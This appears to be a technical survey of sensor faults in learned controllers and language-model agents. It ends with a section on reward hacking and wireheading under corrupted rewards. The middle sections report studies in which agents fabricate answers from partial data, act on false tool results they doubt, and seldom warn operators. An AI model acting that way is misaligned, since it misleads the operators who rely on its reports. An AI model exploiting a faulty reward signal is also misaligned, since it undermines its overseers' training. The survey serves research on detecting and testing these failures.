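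Memory alone didn't explain the transformer's lead. Policies with a running summary occasionally did slightly better than the plain network, but more often they had a larger share of very poor runs. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that missing data disrupts the summary, while a transformer can skip the gaps and use earlier readings. Another transformer, UniTS, did poorly with and without outages, perhaps because it processes the sensors' histories separately before combining them.

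The outages lasted only 1.1 steps on average, so a useful reading was nearly always one or two steps back. Suppose they averaged 100 steps and the transformer stored 16 observations, the length of the policies' training segments. A group of sensors that was down would then have an 86% chance of having been down for all 16 steps, leaving the transformer with no valid reading from it. The experiments therefore show that memory helps with brief gaps, but they don't show whether it helps with permanent faults.

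Other studies also rarely test long outages. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tested two simulated agents that had a learned model of their surroundings, including a memory. Blanking one agent's audio at random on half the steps lowered their success rate only from 91.4% to 85.2%. A simpler version that joined all the sensor inputs into one list succeeded 30.9% of the time. If each step's blanking was independent, the gaps averaged only two steps. *MEMBOT* (2025), which proposes a separately trained memory for robots with intermittent sensors, notes that most earlier work doesn't model outages that persist over time.

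### A limit on the lost reward

To derive their upper limit on the reward lost to outages, Vogt-Lowell and colleagues compare two quantities at each step: the expected future reward of acting on complete readings, and that of acting on readings where zeros replace the failed sensors. S is the sum of the absolute differences, with later steps discounted by γ as usual. Its average μ satisfies

μ ≤ [L_Q × L_π / (1 − γ)] × Σ (1 − uᵢ) × hᵢ

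The terms are:

- L_π is the most that the policy's action can change per unit change in the readings. For the tank's original policy it is 20 watts per degree.
- L_Q is the most that future reward can change per unit change in the action.
- 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all future steps, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.
- 1 − uᵢ is the fraction of time that sensor i is down.
- hᵢ is the average size of its reading, ignoring the sign. Since zero replaces a missing reading, this is also the average error that an outage introduces.

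A single run can be unluckier than average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

S ≤ μ + C × min{ √[2τ ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²)] + (4/3) τ ln(2/δ), 1/(1 − γ) }

Here C is the largest possible loss in one step, L_Q × L_π × Σ Bᵢ, where Bᵢ is the largest possible reading from sensor i. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the starting state of the robot and its sensors stops mattering. Long outages increase τ. A smaller δ gives more certainty but a looser limit.

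This second formula is of little practical use for a walking robot. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 1/(1 − γ) whenever τ exceeds about nine steps. The formula then adds no information, because S can never exceed C/(1 − γ). A robot probably needs more than nine steps to recover from a stumble.

The limit on the average is more informative, since it shows that a policy that reacts less abruptly loses less to outages. But it measures loss relative to the same policy with working sensors, so a policy that ignored its sensors would lose nothing and could still be useless. The proof also covers only policies that act on the current observation alone, so it can't explain why the transformer did better.

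The average also relies on outages being independent of the state of the world. Suppose a thermometer is down 1% of the time and its reading is 1 °C from the average on a typical step. It then contributes 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to the sum. But if heat causes the outages and they happen only when the water is at 95 °C, which is 15 °C from the average, the correct contribution is 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. Similarly, vibration could make a robot's joint sensor lose contact during hard landings, when its reading matters most.

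The assumption can fail even if outages start at random. In a cold room, the water cools while the tank's thermometers are down, so it tends to be colder during long outages. A robot that has lost its readings for 50 steps is also more likely to be off balance. Replacing hᵢ with the average size of the reading during outages corrects the formula. A simulator can compute this average because it still has the true value when the sensor is down.

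### Training with information the policy won't have

Peri et al. and Vogt-Lowell et al. tell the policy which sensors are out. Peri et al. call this a key assumption and acknowledge that detecting the failure is difficult. Sorokin et al. do not give their policy this information, but operators inspect the tokamak's sensors before each experiment, and software replaces the faulty readings with average values.

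Engineers can train a policy that receives no fault information by giving that information to a different network. Algorithms such as PPO train an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which predicts how much reward will follow. Training reinforces an action if the result is better than the critic predicted. A privileged critic also receives information that the actor doesn't get, such as which parts have failed. Engineers discard the critic after training, so the agent doesn't need this information in service.

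Suppose half of the tank's training runs have a weak heater, and the average reward is −2 in normal runs and −10 in faulty ones. A critic without information about the fault predicts −6 for every run. If the actor responds well to the weak heater and gets a reward of −8, that is 2 worse than this critic predicted, so training discourages the response. A critic that receives the fault as an input predicts −10, so the same response is correctly rated 2 better than expected. Over many runs the first critic's errors tend to cancel out, but they make learning much noisier.

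Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, tested this on a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters. Thrusters could weaken, stop working or stick open, and the robot had to reach a target and stay there. The table shows the results with four faulty thrusters; RAFT is their method.

| What the networks know about the faults | Success rate |
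|---|---|
| Actor and critic both know; actor has memory | 82.4% |
| Only the critic knows; actor has memory (RAFT) | 70.2% |
| Only the critic knows; actor has no memory | 66.4% |
| Neither knows; actor has memory | 4.0% |

All four policies trained on the same range of faults. The privileged critic accounted for most of the difference between them, and memory added less than four percentage points. The paper's main comparison is with a policy that scored 4.8%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that policy saw faults in training. The 4.0% policy is therefore a fairer baseline.

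This success may not carry over to sensor faults. The robot's position and speed readings were always correct, so when a weak thruster let it drift off course, the readings showed the error and the policy could correct it. If a position sensor had a constant bias instead, the policy would steer to the wrong place and the readings would show no error. A privileged critic can help the policy learn to use the available information, but it can't add information that the sensors lack.

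A privileged critic can still help if the other sensors make up for the missing ones. When Sorokin and colleagues removed the extra information from their critic, the error at one key point on the plasma's boundary with the 33 sensors missing rose from 2.5 to 3.4 cm.

### Readings that are wrong without warning

Training for missing sensors should give some protection against silent faults, because it discourages reliance on any one sensor. If thermometer A reads 4 °C low in a room at 20 °C, the tank's original policy holds the water at 83.2 °C, but the policy that averages three thermometers holds it at 81.1 °C. If A sticks at 76 °C, the water reaches 96 °C under the original policy and 81.5 °C under the averaging policy. A policy that ignored A would hold it at 80 °C in both cases.

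In robot experiments, training with missing images also gave partial protection against frozen cameras. Suh and colleagues trained the model π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the training samples, then tested it with that camera frozen. The training raised the success rate from 2.7% to 53% with the scene camera frozen and from 0% to 30% with the wrist camera frozen. In a version of the model that doesn't receive the arm's own position, the training reduced the share of steps with excessive joint speed when the wrist camera froze, but raised the share involving contact with other objects from 5.9% to 10%.

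Agents can also be trained directly on silent faults. In *Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference* (2022), Yang, Hung and colleagues blacked out, froze or added noise to the observations of game-playing and pole-balancing agents. During training, each observation was labelled as faulty or not. The agent learned to predict this label and used the prediction to switch between two networks for choosing actions. After training, it received no labels, yet it outperformed the standard methods on every type of fault. In the main setup, each observation had a fixed, independent chance of being faulty, so the results are mostly evidence about brief faults.

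A persistent bias needs different training from random noise. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a dancing humanoid robot whose estimate of its position drifts and stays offset from the true value. Standard training adds a new random error to the estimate at each step. These errors average out, so the policy learns to rely on the estimate. On the real robot, that policy followed the false estimate and sometimes fell. Training with drifting offsets taught the policy to rely less on the estimate. It then followed its intended position less accurately in simulation, with errors of 0.52 to 0.62 metres, but performed better on the real robot.

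Further training removed that protection. Later versions started from the drift-trained policy but were trained without the offsets, and their simulated position error fell back to 0.10 to 0.13 metres. The lower error means that they were relying on the position estimate again. Engineers therefore need to repeat their fault tests after every round of training.

The tokamak may have had a similar problem. In one real experiment, the error at a key point of the plasma's boundary was 6.9 cm, compared with 2.8 cm in an independent simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the raw magnetic readings have a constant offset. The conventional control software has been calibrated to compensate for it, but the learned policy hasn't.

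Training for faults can also make a policy worse when the sensors work properly. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) were interested in drones and driverless vehicles but tested a simulated robot in a maze. In some areas its camera went black, and in others its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, became very noisy. Training with these areas improved navigation through them but generally made it somewhat worse in mazes without faults. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and has a memory, generally handled the faults best. The faults depended on where the robot went, so they also violate the independence assumption in the proof by Vogt-Lowell and colleagues.

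### Current vision-language-action robots

Vision-language-action models such as π0.5 can be insensitive to errors in one sensor and highly sensitive to errors in another. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on simulated tasks with altered hardware. Adding noise to the hand position reported to the models had no measurable effect, apparently because they located the arm by camera. Their average success rate was 93.1%, compared with 93.2% normally. But when the same kind of noise was added to the position estimate of the low-level controller that moves the arm, an error of 2 cm cut one model's success rate from 96% to 47%.

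*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) found the opposite for noise in the hand position. Its seven models kept an average of only 39% of their normal success under this fault, which was the second most harmful after blocked camera views. The two benchmarks may differ in how strong the noise is or which models they test, so engineers can't assume that a model will ignore a sensor just because similar models did in another test.

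Training for one kind of fault doesn't necessarily help with others. Cui and colleagues compared two models with the same design, one of which had extra training on altered images. The extra training raised success from 70% to 87% when the scene camera was twisted, but made no real difference when a calibration error between camera and arm rotated every movement command (the two models scored 66% and 67%). That fault doesn't change the camera image directly, so training on altered images couldn't prepare the model for it.

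### Adapting after the fault

Retraining a large model for every possible fault takes a lot of computation, so some methods leave the policy unchanged and correct its inputs or outputs. For example, the repair method by Ziegler and colleagues replaces suspect readings on walking robots. It helped the Go2 robot, and on another robot, ANYmal C, it raised the number of successful runs from 162 to 265 out of 352. Both tests were in simulation and used a separate model of the policy for each robot.

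*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of imputation to camera images. A network restores images damaged by noise, dead pixels or dirt on the lens before the robot's model receives them. The risk is that a restored image looks normal but is wrong.

Suh and colleagues tried a simpler repair, replacing the model's internal representation of a faulty image with the average representation from training. With the scene camera black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the robot also disturbed other objects in 13.3% of runs, up from 6.7%. They suggest that the black image had made the robot move less, while the model may have treated the average as a valid view and acted on it.

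Other methods correct the actions. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) added a small network that compares each joint's commands with its measured movement and adjusts the arm's next action. This raised the success rate from 24.8% to 59.3% when the locked joint was one that had never failed in training. But the method depends on working joint sensors. If a sensor stuck at one value, the joint would appear locked, and the network might compensate for a joint fault that didn't exist.

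### Can tolerance hide a fault?

A policy that copes well with a fault may leave operators unaware that a sensor needs repair. Suppose each of the tank's thermometers fails independently once every ten years on average, and the policy can cope with one failure but not two. If operators replace a failed thermometer within a week, two will be out at once about every 870 years. If nobody notices the first failure, two will be out after about eight years on average, so tolerating the first fault only delays the policy's failure.

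A high success rate can also hide harm. Suh and colleagues tested a real robot arm with its scene camera black, and it succeeded in nine out of ten trials. In two of those nine, it touched something it shouldn't have, which never happened when the camera was working.

These are good reasons to report faults separately from task performance, but not to prefer a fragile policy. Cassie can topple if its power is cut, so a policy that keeps it walking gives operators time to respond. Policies like those of Peri and colleagues already need a detector to supply the flags, and the same flags can alert an operator. The objection is stronger for policies that cope without flags, because they can work without a detector.

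Making a policy report its own faults may reduce its performance. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested a version in which a network estimated the state of each thruster in human-readable form, then passed the estimate to the policy. Its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than RAFT's. A separate network could make the same estimate for operators without passing it to the policy, which should avoid that drop. This network would still miss faults that leave no trace in the readings, so operators would also need to calibrate the sensors regularly, even while the agent appears to be working well.

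## Checking how language-model agents treat faulty readings

A language-model agent uses a large language model, a network that generates text, to decide what to do next. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a thermometer. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. Developers rarely train such an agent on the sensors it will use, so it has usually had no practice with their missing or wrong readings. Its response to a bad reading depends on its general training and its prompt, the written instructions it starts with.

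### How a reading reaches the model

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used language models to hold a temperature on a small laboratory device with two heaters. The prompt contained the sensor readings as structured data, the physical limits and a required reply format. A simulation tested each proposed heater setting, and a conservative fallback took over if the model found no valid setting in a fixed number of tries. The model controlled the temperature about as well as a conventional controller. However, these safeguards check the proposed actions and not the readings, so a wrong heater setting can pass the test if the simulation starts from a false temperature.

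For the heated tank, a tool might return `{"sensor": "A", "celsius": 76.0}`. This output is the same whether the water is at 76 °C or the thermometer is stuck at that reading while the water heats to 96 °C. The agent can find the error only by comparing the reading with other information, such as earlier readings, the heater power or thermometer B. A cut connection is easier to notice because the tool usually returns an error message.

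An agent that disregards a false reading hasn't necessarily detected the fault. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) describes models that followed what users told them even when correct sensor data contradicted it. Numerical readings had almost no influence on the models' decisions. This happened specifically when the data was in numerical form, so it wasn't general caution about sensors. Testers therefore need to check that an agent both uses correct readings and resists wrong ones.

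### Noticing a wrong value

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 tasks with simulated services, including a file system, travel booking and vehicle controls. Each faulty run contained one fault, after which the tools worked normally. Three kinds of fault produced an error message. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%. A separate language model, which did not know whether there had been a fault, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

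| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 306 | 26.8% |
| Wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Error message | 936 | 91.3% |

The agents missed 41% of the wrong values. The true figure may be higher, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked. If they raise false alarms equally often when there is a fault, they noticed only (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8) ≈ 44% of the wrong values, compared with 88% of the error messages. The true figure could also be lower than 41%, because an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

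Incomplete data is also easy to miss. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults in files, databases and a local web server. They graded each final answer as correct, an honest failure (such as reporting that the data was unavailable) or a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact).

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
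|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run with partial data, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Calling this "fabrication" is harsh, because the agent correctly summed the data it had. This case is also the most like a sensor fault, where an agent reasons correctly from a false reading.

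Kaynar and colleagues also kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a refusal. This is good evidence that plausible content, rather than task difficulty, causes the fabrication. When the data was partial or corrupted, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, so they rarely looked for a second reading.

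It is unclear whether longer reasoning helps an agent notice faulty readings. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds recovered about equally often. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the same four agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan counted doubts that the agents expressed, while Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers. Neither study supports choosing a reasoning model as a safeguard against bad sensors.

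### Acting on a doubt

An agent can notice that a value is wrong and use it anyway. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from web searches, other language models summarising documents, and an arithmetic program. In the arithmetic test, which is the closest to a sensor fault, they multiplied or divided each result by a random factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

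| Tool | Used the false result | Used it although the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column covers only problems that the model had answered correctly on its own in at least two of three attempts, so inability to solve them doesn't explain these errors. The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In arithmetic, Muse Glimmer-30B used 4.9% of the false results and GPT-5.4-nano used 60.4%.

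Two Qwen models usually noticed a conflict before giving the false result as their answer in the arithmetic runs. Their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs and included the correct value in 64% to 73%. An agent that reads a thermometer has less to go on, because it can't calculate the water temperature without a model of the tank. In the web searches, agents were also more likely to accept false answers about facts that change quickly than about facts that never change. Temperature changes quickly too, so agents that depend on sensors may also be prone to this error.

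In Kraishan's trials, agents finished in the expected state 55.6% of the time when they noticed a fault and 55.7% when they didn't. Noticing seemed to help when Kraishan compared faults of the same kind, but the advantage became uncertain after allowing for differences between models. Wrong values barely affected how often runs ended in the expected state, because the fault changed only what the agent read. In the tank, by contrast, an agent that reads 76 °C adds heat, so a false reading soon changes the water's temperature too.

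Using a faulty tool can be worse than having no tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared correct, missing and misleading tool results while keeping everything else the same. With a working calculator, the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of 100 school mathematics problems. It solved 52% when the calculator returned nothing useful and 14% when the results were off by about 10%. In searches for facts, GPT-4o scored 65.8 with correct results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones.

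For the tank in a room at 20 °C, a constant 300 watts also works better than following a thermometer stuck at 76 °C.

These faults were persistent. When only the first search was misleading and later ones worked, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its 22.3 with no search results and not far below its 44.8 with correct ones. So an agent may recover from a spike in a sensor's readings, but a permanently stuck thermometer never gives it a later correct reading to recover with.

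### Reporting the fault

Operators can repair a faulty sensor only if they know about the fault, and agents' answers rarely mention it. In search and arithmetic runs where agents used a false result, Yang and colleagues found a warning in only 4.2% of the final answers. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse, and without it the share was 1.5%.

An agent may express doubt about a reading and still act on it. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B often sounded less certain when its tool was misleading, but still followed the false information. Expressing more uncertainty at the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery. Testers should therefore judge whether an agent has stopped trusting a reading by what it does next, and check separately whether it tells the operator.

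### What prompts and checks change

Telling an agent to be careful is the simplest remedy, but its effects are small. Kraishan told two models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected 59.6% of wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Yang and colleagues had more success telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. Across six models, use of false arithmetic results fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool worked. Use of false web search results fell only from 75.4% to 70.0%.

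Reliability labels only slightly reduced agents' use of false search results in a study by Yang and colleagues. Agents used 70.3% of the false results labelled "low" and 74.9% of those labelled "high". A status flag on a sensor reading is the same kind of label, so an agent may still use a flagged reading.

Training the models to resist false search results also had little effect. The best method lowered one model's use of them by 4.7 points, but also lowered its accuracy on correct results by 1.7 points.

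Kaynar and colleagues tested a separate monitor that combined a second language model with ordinary code. The code checked that the main figures in an answer appeared in the tool results, and recalculated totals and averages. If a check failed, the agent had one chance to revise its answer. Across all faults, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never intervened, because its step-by-step supervision began only after an error message. The final check didn't help either when the answer followed correctly from the incomplete rows. The same check would miss a faulty reading in the tank. If the tool returns 76 °C and the agent reports 76 °C, the answer matches the data even if the water is at 96 °C. To catch the error, the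 monitor needs a second thermometer or a physical model to compare the reading with.

Asking the tool again has a similar limit, because a stuck thermometer would repeat the same false reading and pass a consistency check. Zhang and colleagues tried such a check, accepting a result only if repeated queries gave consistent answers. It helped one model and harmed another. Even when the check correctly rejected false results, the gain depended on how well the model could answer without them. An agent that rejects thermometer A also needs a fallback, such as the median of the remaining thermometers or a constant 300 watts.

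### Errors that persist through long runs

An agent that relies on sensors may work for days, so an early mistake has time to spread. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Half of the errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in seven.

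An agent, tool or checker flagged something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the false belief or other error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it. The equivalent in the tank would be lowering the power after an alarm while still believing that the water is at 76 °C.

These figures exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent used the evidence and succeeded. Most of the errors were the agents' own wrong decisions or inventions rather than faulty tool results. A language model did the classification, and no one checked its classifications against human judgments. The study can still help testers decide what to record. If a tester notes when the false belief starts, when contradicting evidence arrives and whether the belief changes, the record will show which step failed.

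### Tests with instruments, robots and plant data

Nearly all the experiments so far test software faults in databases, search engines and calculators, where agents that trusted a faulty output did no physical damage. The faults also rarely resembled slow drift, which is harder to notice because the readings never jump suddenly. Many of the models tested are small, or old by the standards of late 2026. Yang and colleagues tested four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on web searches, and each used about half of the false results. Stronger models can therefore be misled too, but their results with real sensors could be quite different.

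There is much less evidence from physical systems. In Joy's robot-arm simulation, the language model planned all the movements from a single observation taken before the arm moved. It had no second observation for comparison, so it had little chance of noticing that the first was out of date. The software checked the format of each plan and rejected all 15 that Joy had deliberately damaged, but the outdated block height passed through because a format check can't catch a false position.

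*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports a test with a fault closer to a biased meter. Three commercial language models had to explain the decisions of an agent that controls a power grid. For ten steps, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand the agent observed. None of the models flagged a problem, and one described the agent's extra generation as a routine response. But the offset was only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, and the paper acknowledges that a simple statistical detector might have missed it too. Without a test of such a detector, the result doesn't show that the language models were unusually poor at the task.

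In an automated laboratory, a low reading may mean that the robot made a mistake, that the measurement is ambiguous, or that the substance has no effect. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that only an independent physical reference can separate these cases, and that a monitor's own confidence is no substitute. Models that watch the robot through a camera don't yet provide a dependable check. On *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in a chemistry laboratory, four general-purpose open models scored between 47% and 60% at detecting failures and between 31% and 42% at classifying them. The benchmark tests handling failures rather than sensor faults.

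### Language models as fault diagnosers

Language models can also look for faults in data from other equipment. They are attractive for this because they can combine readings with manuals and maintenance notes and explain their conclusions to an operator, but their accuracy on the readings themselves is less impressive.

*Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano on hourly data from a simulated air-conditioning system. It scored detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of faulty hours that raise an alarm). Both models reached 0.84, and a set of simple statistical rules reached 0.85.

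These high scores are about what a detector would get by flagging every hour as faulty. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that roughly 72% of the hours were faulty, so flagging every hour would give a precision of 0.72, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.72/(1 + 0.72) ≈ 0.84. The models had flagged nearly every hour. Giving them the correct answers to earlier cases didn't reliably help, and most versions still predicted faults during a long fault-free period.

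The faults were refrigerant leaks, compressor failures and blocked filters. Lee and colleagues left the harder task of telling these faults apart from sensor drift to future work.

Newer models do better. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. Each had to classify 150 runs as normal operation or one of five kinds of fault, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. Kim also trained a specialist model, a simple statistical classifier, on data from the plant.

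| Diagnosis by | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.67% |
| Language model that sees the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect choice between the first and third | 92.76% |

The specialist's advice improved the language models' answers, but using the specialist alone would have been better still. When the specialist was right and the language model had been wrong, the final answer was still wrong in 140 of 295 cases. When the language model had been right and the specialist was wrong, the advice made the final answer wrong in only 15 of 99 cases.

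In Kim's study, the models' main error was trusting a tool too little, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found. Kim's prompt may explain part of the difference, because it stated that the specialist's prediction was not itself physical evidence. Models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the specialist's corrections but kept only 25% of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct answers and accepted none of the corrections. Telling the models to weigh both sources reduced harmful changes but increased missed corrections, and accuracy didn't improve.

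Better evidence can make a diagnosis harder to overturn. When Kim added to data from machine bearings the vibration frequencies that each kind of damage should produce, six of the seven models became less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after bad advice. For the tank, the equivalent would be giving the agent the equation that links heater power to temperature. Kim's only data from real production equipment was a small sample from a machine that etches semiconductor wafers. In that sample, wrong advice overturned six of 23 correct diagnoses, while simply asking again overturned none.

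These results favour leaving detection to conventional software and using the language model for the steps after it. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a plant controller in which conventional software monitors the sensors and identifies the fault, and language models then plan the recovery. A language model could also help correct measurements by reading plant documents to find which instruments are independent of each other, while a numerical model makes the correction. The language model would then not have to judge every reading, but an error in the documents could still lead it to choose a bad reference.

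### A short test for the tank

A language-model agent can be tested on a simulation of the heated tank. The agent has two tools. One returns the readings of thermometers A, B and C, and the other sets the heater power. Its instructions are to hold the water at 80 °C and to report any equipment problem. It acts every ten minutes for six simulated hours, and the change in each case starts after the first hour.

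| Case | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | hold about 300 watts and report no fault |
| Room cools from 20 to 10 °C | raise the power to about 350 watts and don't blame a thermometer |
| A returns an error message | use B and C, and report A |
| A reads 4 °C low | use B and C, and report A |
| A sticks at 76 °C | use B and C, and report A |
| All three return error messages | hold 300 watts and report the loss |

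Run each case 20 times and record four results for every run:

- Noticing: does any of the agent's text question the reading, and how long after the fault began?
- Acting: do its heater settings stop following A?
- Reporting: does its message to the operator name the right thermometer?
- True temperature: how far did the simulated water get from 80 °C?

The first two cases measure false alarms. Without them, an agent that always reported thermometer A as faulty would look excellent. The plain policy, run on the median of the three thermometers, serves as a comparison. If it keeps the water closer to 80 °C than the language model does when A is faulty, the language model is adding risk without improving control.

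The next test repeats the stuck-thermometer case with B and C removed. An agent that responds with an extra 80 watts should expect the water to warm by about 1.1 °C in ten minutes and 5.6 °C in an hour, so a reading that stays at 76 °C is strong evidence of a fault. Another test repeats the 4 °C bias with A alone, but the bias starts before the run and the agent isn't told the room temperature. The agent should then say that it can't tell the bias from a colder room, and a confident diagnosis counts as an error even if it is correct.

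If an agent completes twenty runs of a case without failing, its failure rate in that case could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Twenty runs are enough to reject a poor agent, but not to approve an agent for a real heater.

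## Judging whether an agent will exploit a faulty reward sensor

A false reading can mislead an agent's next action. If the agent is still learning and the fault inflates its measured reward, training can also teach the agent to cause the fault. Researchers call this reward hacking, or wireheading when the agent interferes with the reward signal itself. Only some faults lead to reward hacking, and engineers can often work out in advance which ones.

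### Noise and inflated reward

Random error in the reward slows learning but rarely changes what the agent learns. If each reward has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 rewards is accurate to about 0.01. In the heated tank, ordinary thermometer noise changes the average reward from 0 to −0.4 at 80 °C and from −1 to −1.01 at 81 °C, so 80 °C still scores best.

If a fault always makes the reward in one state 0.5 too high, the agent's estimate of that reward will still be about 0.5 too high after 10,000 visits. Such a fault can affect one step in 1,000 during early exploration and nearly every step once the agent has learned to go where the reward is highest. A fault that lowers the reward affects fewer steps as the agent learns to avoid the states where it occurs.

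Even random errors do more harm when they inflate the reward. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested goal-reaching agents with some rewards given the wrong sign. Rewarding failures hurt learning much more than leaving successes unrewarded. One likely reason is that failures are common early in training. If an agent succeeds on one step in 100 and 5% of failures earn a reward, it gets about five false rewards for every true one. These errors were random, so the agents had no particular state to seek out to get false rewards.

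### The corrupt reward decision process

Everitt and colleagues put the true reward Ṙ and the corruption function C, which the first section introduced, into a model called a corrupt reward Markov decision process (CRMDP). It has six parts, ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩:

- S is the set of states and A is the set of actions.
- R is the set of possible rewards, which lie between 0 and 1.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
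- Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s.
- C(s, r) turns a true reward r in state s into the observed one, R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)).

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and that only its reward can be wrong. This problem is easier than the one in the tank, where a fault in thermometer A corrupts both the agent's knowledge of the state and its reward. They leave that harder case as an open question.

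Regret measures the agent's performance. It is the true reward that the best possible policy would collect in t steps minus the true reward that the agent collects. Because the agent doesn't know T, Ṙ or C, it is judged by its worst regret over all the worlds it might be in.

A no-free-lunch theorem shows that no agent can do well if every kind of corruption is possible. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function is C(s, 1 − r). The two changes cancel out, so the agent observes the same reward in both worlds and behaves the same way.

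Let G be the true reward that the agent collects over t steps in the original world, and let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect there. In the mirror world the agent collects t − G, and the most that any policy could collect is t − m. The agent's regret is therefore

- M − G in the original world, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have.

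The house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower therefore can't tell whether the high reward for showering or the lower reward for baking a cake is false. The theorem allows faults that reverse the reward for every activity in the house, which a real short circuit can't do. The theorem is best read as a reason to write down which faults are possible, because an agent can't learn that from its reward alone.

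### Using the reward only as evidence

One idea is to build an agent that maximises its best estimate of the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. Such an agent would gain nothing by inflating the observed reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can still fail, even if the observed reward is corrupt in only two states, the agent can go to any state and stay there, and most states have a fairly high true reward.

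Suppose there are ten states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The agent visits all of them and decides that the one showing 1 is probably the best. It is right if every reading is correct. But the agent would see the same readings in a world where the true rewards of the states showing 0.1 and 1 are swapped. There it would make the same choice and earn 0.1 per step instead of 1. With n such states, the loss is 1 − 1/n per step, which is close to the maximum when n is large. Revisiting the states doesn't help, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state.

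This is also a worst case, and an agent that knows how its sensor fails can do better. Rewards from a working thermometer vary a little from one reading to the next. If the tank's agent knows this, it can treat a long run of rewards of exactly 0 as a sign that the thermometer is stuck. Treating reward as evidence therefore helps when the agent has a good model of the faults or some way to cross-check the reward.

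### Q-learning in a gridworld

Everitt and colleagues also tested ordinary learning agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The agents could move or stay put, and each ran for a million steps. The table shows average rewards over 100 runs.

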